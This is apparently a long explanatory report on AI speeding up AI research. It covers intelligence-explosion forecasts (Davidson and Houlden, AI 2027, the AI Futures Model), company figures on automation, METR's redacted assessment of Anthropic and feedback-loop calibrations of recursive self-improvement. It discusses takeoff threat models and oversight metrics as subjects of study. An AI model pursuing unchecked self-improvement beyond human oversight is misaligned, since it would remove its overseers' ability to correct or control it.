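| Learning from far more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 |
| Spending all of the learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
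| Combining the advantages of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low values together gives about 10^4, and multiplying the high values gives about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the high estimate to 10^10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice. Including the first step brings the total to between 10^6 and 10^16. At a tenfold increase in effective compute per year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

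The largest factor has the most detailed argument behind it. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses and, at one observation a second, takes in about 10^9 observations in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule for language models is to train on about 20 pieces of data for every parameter. If the rule also held for brains, with synapses as the parameters, a smaller model trained on much more data could match a brain's performance with roughly 30,000 times less computation. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for brains, and one observation a second is a rough guess.

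The other factors are mostly guesses, and multiplying them assumes the gains don't overlap. The savings from separate improvements to the Transformer largely did overlap. Even the low end of the range, a millionfold gain, is much more than anyone has measured in AI training. The biggest gain Davidson and Houlden could find was a roughly 100-fold reduction, over three years, in the training needed to match GPT-2. They call the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty".

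On the median path, progress in the first year depends only moderately on the distance to the limit. The first year brings about 3.4 years of progress if the limit is 6 years of progress away, and about 5.2 if it is 16 years of progress away. The distance matters much more when r is high. Software then keeps accelerating until it is close to the limit, so the limit largely determines total progress.

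### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The forecast of the explosion in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland picked a series of milestones, guessed how many years people would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help or larger training runs, and divided each guess by how much AI would speed up the work. They started from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineer but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario assumes this arrives in March 2027.

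| Next milestone | Years people would need | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person | 4 (15% chance of no delay) | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | 19 | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, vastly better than people at every mental task | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

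For example, the 19 years of human work in the second row would take nine months at 25 times human speed and four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises during that work, and the median dates are four months apart.

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the whole explosion takes about a year at the median. But the 80% range for how long humans would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025, the forecasters added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Davidson and Houlden compared the forecast with their own model and estimated a 20% chance of an explosion faster than its median.

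The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* at the end of December 2025. The model covers the automation of coding, then the automation of research taste, and then the period after AI has made human researchers obsolete. The forecasters expect an explosion to come mainly from better taste. They use three quantities to calculate whether taste alone could sustain one: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

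A fast explosion is less likely in the new model than in the old one. In the old model, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes about 30% less time than the one before, so if the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into 20 months. In the new model, with median inputs and only taste improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so the first four would take 6, 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. Most of the difference comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, based on how fast AI has gone from matching weak human performers to matching strong ones on a variety of measures.

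The more detailed model is not necessarily more reliable. METR counted 33 parameters in it and pointed out that changing one of them, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter mainly affects when an explosion could start, and the forecasters trust the model less on how fast an explosion would go.

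The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April and August 2026. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), addressed the problem with time horizons by adding two other ways to forecast the automation of coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. It also added explicit simulations of training runs to the model, which had left out the time needed to train a new system before an improvement could take effect. Including that time made the modelled explosion somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. In a personal forecast, Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would put at least six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task.

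The same update compares the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events and finds that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. This supports the scenario's forecast of the years before full automation, but it is little evidence about the explosion, which the scenario places after the period compared.

### What changes when chips and investment respond

All of Davidson and Houlden's results assume that no new chips arrive. Under their assumption that compute has driven half of recent progress, buying chips at the recent rate would add about half a year of progress each year, plus any gains from running more experiments. That is small compared with 4.4 years of progress from software, but it would matter a great deal if the software feedback loop failed to sustain itself.

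The AI Futures Model includes growing compute, so it assigns a lower probability to very slow outcomes than the old forecast did. It does not include AI speeding up chip design, chip production or the wider economy, which is partly why Eli Lifland adjusted its results. His adjustment raised the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within one year only from 26% to 30%, but raised the chance within three years from 43% to 60%. Better chips and more factories take time, so they can speed up a slow explosion more than a fast one.

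They can also cause an explosion that software alone could not, as Davidson and colleagues show with their model of a network of industries.

Software and chips can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8%, and 1% more chips lets a company buy 0.8% more new chips each year. Both figures are below 1%, so growth in each would slow down on its own. Suppose also that 1% more chips speeds up software progress by 0.3%, and 1% better software earns the company enough to buy 0.3% more new chips each year. If software and chips both grow by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, which is more than 1%, so growth accelerates. If each connection added only 0.1%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would still slow down.

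Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the model, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This result holds even if only people can do some tasks, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

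## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin once AI has taken over all the research. By late 2026, AI had taken over part of it, and AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much it helped. In October, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about twelve times as fast, while Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. These reports are compatible because Anthropic's figure is for how fast its staff work, not how fast its research progresses.

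### Four measures that are easy to confuse

- The code share is the fraction of a company's new code that AI writes.
- The AI-led share is the fraction of research work that AI mostly does by itself while people supervise.
- The staff speed-up is how much faster employees do their own work with AI than without it.
- The speed-up of overall progress is how much faster the company's models improve.

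AI can write a very large share of the code while adding almost nothing to the growth of AI capability. Suppose coding takes up 20% of researchers' time, AI writes 90% of the code, and coding becomes ten times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 82, so researchers work 1.22 times as fast. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort and experiment compute has two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assume, research effort rises by a factor of 1.22^(1/3), or about 7%. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute for the other half, overall progress becomes only about 3% faster.

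The table repeats the last two steps for larger staff speed-ups, on the assumption that compute keeps growing at its old rate and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

| Staff speed-up | Overall speed-up if labour's weight is one third | If labour's weight is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 1.64 | 2.23 |

AI can also speed up research a lot even when the AI-led share of tasks is low. If AI helped with every task but led none, the AI-led share would be zero, yet everyone might work twice as fast.

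### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

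Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Staff also give Claude jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

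Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the code figures are still very informative. Kwa (2026) assumes that each new line of code is as good and as concise as the old ones. He finds that, under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

If every project needed a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code would mean eight times as many projects. The gain is smaller if researchers can partly replace other work with code. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula, research output would grow by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2 if code has a weight of one third, and by about 1.5 if it has a weight of one fifth. These estimates assume that the extra code is as valuable as the rest, which is doubtful because people use code for less valuable things when it becomes nearly free, as the 800 fixes suggest.

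Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

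Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously. These ratings are a model's judgement of its own usefulness, so they need an outside check. They also describe who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. It picked out 129 moments in real work sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It gave several Claude models the work up to each of those moments and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It judged the model's step better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November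 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% figure is not evidence that Claude has better judgement than the staff. The 13-point rise between models is more informative. With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

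Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The result is impressive, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's research as a whole is moving.

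### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains what a literal fourfold productivity gain would mean. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings, reading and thinking. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

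The best-known evidence against relying on self-reports is a trial from early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks in projects the developers knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

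That result is out of date as a measure of how useful AI is, because the models were far weaker than those of late 2026. It still matters for interpreting surveys, because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and published results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. The trial probably understated the benefit, because 30–50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would presumably have helped a lot on those tasks.

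Trials that require people to work without AI get harder to run as AI gets more useful, so METR also turned to surveys. Between February and April 2026 it questioned 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers (Backlist, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). The median respondent said that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). The median answer for speed was 3 times. When METR used the same wording to ask about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

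METR had expected the answers on speed to be higher than those on value. Someone who writes three times as many analysis scripts may learn only a little more, because the first script was the most important. Respondents also had to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer they have worked with it. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only 3% of respondents gave answers inconsistent enough for METR to consider removing them, but a person's answers can be consistent and still all be wrong by the same factor.

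### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Surveys and code counts can't show whether a company's models are improving faster. METR examined this directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The review lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

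METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

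| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. But the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval in the second row is wider mainly because METR has to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. If the hardest questions are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, recent models have improved more. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so we can't determine from the benchmarks alone whether the rate of progress rose slightly or nearly tripled.

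METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that part of the later rise isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. These explanations have opposite implications, and METR did not choose between them.

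Evidence from unreleased models makes an acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimate from an earlier 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes the later increase look larger.

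Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and success on a test doesn't guarantee useful work. According to METR's *Notes*, METR had found earlier in 2026 that the maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

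Mowshowitz reports that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR read its own expectations into ambiguous data.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration that Anthropic was experiencing in October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as the year before, AI would have added 0.8 to the old rate of 1, and other causes 0.2. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as the year before, so AI would have made it about 1.7 times, rather than twice, as fast as it would otherwise have been.

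METR reached the 80% by weighing causes against each other, not by calculating it from a formula. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not explain the change. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program but now tried far more ideas. METR judged that by October 2026, AI was the main reason progress was still fast.

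Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share. METR calls its 80% figure subjective and very uncertain, and readers cannot check it because Anthropic removed the reasons from the published version. The terms of the work let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, and let METR say that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The published assessment includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

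Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research at the company, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but it would have let others weigh the evidence.

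METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on this finding too.

### What a doubling would imply about staff

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling. In Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the calculation has three steps:

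1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on software. If each accounted for half of earlier progress and compute kept growing at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software had accounted for two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
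2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as on labour. If the two have equal weight and experiment compute doesn't change, the staff speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, so between 4 and 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, keeping up the new pace takes a larger boost than starting it did, perhaps about 10.

Cotra compares the result to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

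The result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement may be a coincidence. If labour's weight is one third, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the second step requires cubing instead of squaring, which turns 2 to 3 into 8 to 27 before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. If some of the new pace comes from hiring, the boost from AI could be smaller.

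Still, the calculation removes one reason to dismiss large self-reports, which is that they seem to contradict smaller gains in overall progress. If experiments matter as much as labour, a twelvefold staff speed-up should roughly double overall progress.

### Disagreements over Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed their claims about automated research. METR criticised the February 2026 report for relying on a small staff survey with coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

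METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It based its agreement on other information, including its own tests of the model.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR also saw the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor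 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI speeding up research. Cotra explains that a model crosses it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already had.

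The public evidence doesn't quite establish a doubling. METR's comparison begins in March 2024 and includes the slow stretch before October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, so twice METR's average pace could be less than twice the fastest one. But the estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.9 and 2 to mean much, and a company that waits for proof of a doubling will recognise it late.

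### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading companies have published less that bears on overall progress. OpenAI's best-known figure is the 100-fold rise, over six months, in the share of its research compute that runs coding models for its own staff. That share must have started at 1% or lower. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would leave a much smaller share for experiments. The figure shows that OpenAI considered the models worth much more of its compute, but it doesn't show how much research they produced. The company may also have moved from suggestions that take little compute to long-running agents that use far more for each useful result.

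In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This had little effect on overall progress, and an internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

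A month later, the company's position sounded different. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Kavukcuoglu was using the weakest of the usual definitions, AI helping to build its successors. AI could be a major source of gains while overall progress stayed on trend, if it did work that people used to do or made up for ideas becoming harder to find. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. But the remark was not backed by any measurement, so the October report is better evidence, at least for the period it covers.

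Google's result also makes it risky to generalise from Anthropic. AI may help one company more than the other, or their indexes may respond differently to the same kind of progress. Nobody has applied METR's method to both.

### Better ways to measure it

Another way to measure the speedup is to count what research produces. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for signs that language models had accelerated discoveries in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can check such records, and nobody has to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. They are less suited to measuring AI research, because companies keep their most valuable algorithms secret. A count can also rise because more people are searching, or because AI makes many minor discoveries and few important ones.

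Records of AI agents at work can also be used to estimate the speedup. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff. An analyst can estimate how long the work in each transcript would have taken a person without AI and compare that with the time the staff spent. This gives an upper bound on the speedup, because staff would not have done some of that work by hand.

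Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. They point out that existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering and neglect how researchers generate and choose ideas. Several of their metrics would help to separate the four measures:

- Records of how researchers spend their time would show which tasks still need people. If coding has fallen from 40% of the week to 5%, even faster coding will add little.
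- Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would replace self-reports, though they take much more effort than a survey.
- Staff numbers, the division of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of wages would show whether a company is replacing labour. None is conclusive alone, since the capital share also rises when a company simply buys more chips.
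- Surveys and tests that separate safety research from capabilities research would show whether AI speeds up one more than the other.

Other metrics concern oversight, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it may do without approval, and how many of its errors people miss. The metrics are most useful in combination. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

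Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

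The most informative data are also the most useful to competitors, so adding outside evaluators would not solve the problem METR had with redactions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Officials could then see whether other companies' progress has sped up as much as Anthropic's, without any company learning how another achieved its speedup.

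## Whether the present feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

By October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and METR thinks AI was the main cause. This doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can also double the pace.

Suppose every gain in AI software makes AI better at research, which leads to a further gain half as large. A 1% improvement by human researchers then brings another 0.5%, which brings 0.25%, and so on, for a total of about 2%. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the feedback. But human researchers have to keep making the initial improvements, and if they stop, progress dies out.

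The strength of the loop is the fraction that comes back, here 0.5. It equals the three-term product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, and it must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. In their model, if staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of constant strength below 1 eventually makes progress 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as it would be without the loop.

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no feedback |
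|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A company can therefore become several times faster and still rely on hiring and new chips for its pace. Whether it could do without them depends on how much research effort each further gain in capability adds.

### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take r to be 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. In Epoch AI's data, models score about 6.5 points higher for each unit of log compute, which means 2.7 times as much training compute. Assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute, the condition becomes:

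1 × (research effort gained per point) × 6.5 > 1

Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. (These percentages are natural logarithms. Compounded in the ordinary way, the threshold is about 17%.)

Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by 7.1 points. With r at 1, research effort also has to triple to keep up the pace, so each point has to raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

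No study has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from two years of progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, that is:

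ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

The loop's strength is then 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise research effort about 12-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate". The gain also covers only people's own output. If labour and experiment compute each have half the weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to 4.3% per point. If labour's weight is one third, the figure falls to 2.9%. The division also mixes two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

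But the current figure is probably above the average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised research effort only 1.2-fold and the last eight raised it 3.3-fold. The average would still be 9% per point, but the recent figure would be 15%, almost exactly the threshold.

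### If software is improving faster than assumed

Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold growth in efficiency per year, but calculate the threshold only for 3-fold growth. The other rows below come from the same formula, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Growth in efficiency | r | Needed per point | Strength at 9% per point | At 4.3% | At 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
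| 3-fold a year | 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

With 10-fold growth, the survey figure passes the test if taken at face value, but not if labour counts for only part of research effort.

The 10-fold rate is also hard to reconcile with Claude's scores. At 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency, software progress alone would add 15 points a year. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, and Anthropic was presumably also using more training compute. Either Anthropic's software improved less than 10-fold a year, or a unit of log efficiency adds fewer than 6.5 points, which would raise the threshold again.

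Two other corrections would make the test harder to pass. If research effort now grows fivefold a year because companies run so many coding agents, while efficiency still triples, r falls to 0.68 and each point has to add about 23%. If half the benefit of better algorithms depends on ever larger training runs, the threshold with fixed training compute doubles to 31%.

The calibration also needs a correction in the other direction, because it counts only the software gains that make AI more capable. Other gains reduce the compute needed to run AI, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second loop whose strength adds to the first. If the first loop had a strength of 0.56 and the second 0.5, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they would.

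The second loop looks weak at present. In July 2026, METR published a test in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. If extra spending on agents achieves so little, making them cheaper won't help much.

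In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR's later findings add

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, after the calibration. Unlike the calibration, it estimates AI's effect on the company's overall progress rather than on its staff's output.

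METR's best guesses imply that without AI, Anthropic's progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. If the new pace has settled, the formula above gives a feedback strength of 1 − 1.2/2, or 0.4. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and those figures give strengths of about 0.2 and 0.5, which, like 0.4, are well below 1.

But the pace may not have settled. A company whose loop had a strength of 1.2 would also pass through a doubling on its way to a tripling and beyond. The estimate could also be too high, because a sudden boost to research brings a burst of progress that slows once researchers have used up the easier ideas. One comparison between two periods is not enough to tell these cases apart. A series of comparisons could be enough if it showed how much research effort rose with each further gain in the index.

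Anthropic's staff have given two rough estimates for such a series, putting AI's benefit at about 4 times in March 2026 and 12 times in October. Taken literally, these figures imply that research labour tripled in between. That would meet the 15% threshold only if Anthropic's best model gained no more than about 7 points over those months, or 3.6 points if labour has half the weight. But the staff were asked a different question each time, and the October figure came from emoji votes. METR also used Anthropic's own index instead of the public one, as the economics blogger Noah Smith notes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), so a point may not represent the same gain on both.

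The kind of task in the index also matters. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that companies now train models specifically on problems whose answers a program can check, and that benchmarks consist of the same kind of problem. If so, a higher score shows real progress on such problems, including code, but not necessarily on the other abilities AI would need to improve itself.

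Finally, Anthropic kept hiring and buying chips throughout, so METR could not observe whether the faster pace would survive without them.

### Data that companies could publish

Companies could use their own accounts to supply the most uncertain number in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gain in research effort per point of capability equals γ × S, where γ (gamma) is the value of one more point of capability relative to running more copies of the AI, and S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

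Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would reach the 15% threshold only if it spent more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers. At 0.15, even spending the entire budget would fall just short. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the required share of the budget drops to between 24% and 49%.

No company publishes this share, but it seems to be rising quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day each during the summer of 2026. At $7,000 a day, that would be $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days, so AI labour may already cost as much as human labour for this group. The formula, however, depends on the average across the company, including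 its experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish several other things:

- The compute used to train models since 2024, including the part used after pretraining. Outsiders need this to estimate how fast efficiency is growing.
- Total research spending each year, with a price index suited to it, and its division between staff, experiments and AI researchers.
- Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.
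- Randomised trials of what extra capability is worth. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, which would measure the 15% directly. Most existing studies compare AI with no AI.
- Results from AI agents on real training problems, including what the same money buys from agents, people, or both together, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.
- Spending on data and changes in revenue, which would show how far better AI pays for more research.

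They also suggest open-ended interviews with staff about where AI still falls short. Chan and colleagues would require companies to report such figures and would place auditors inside those companies.

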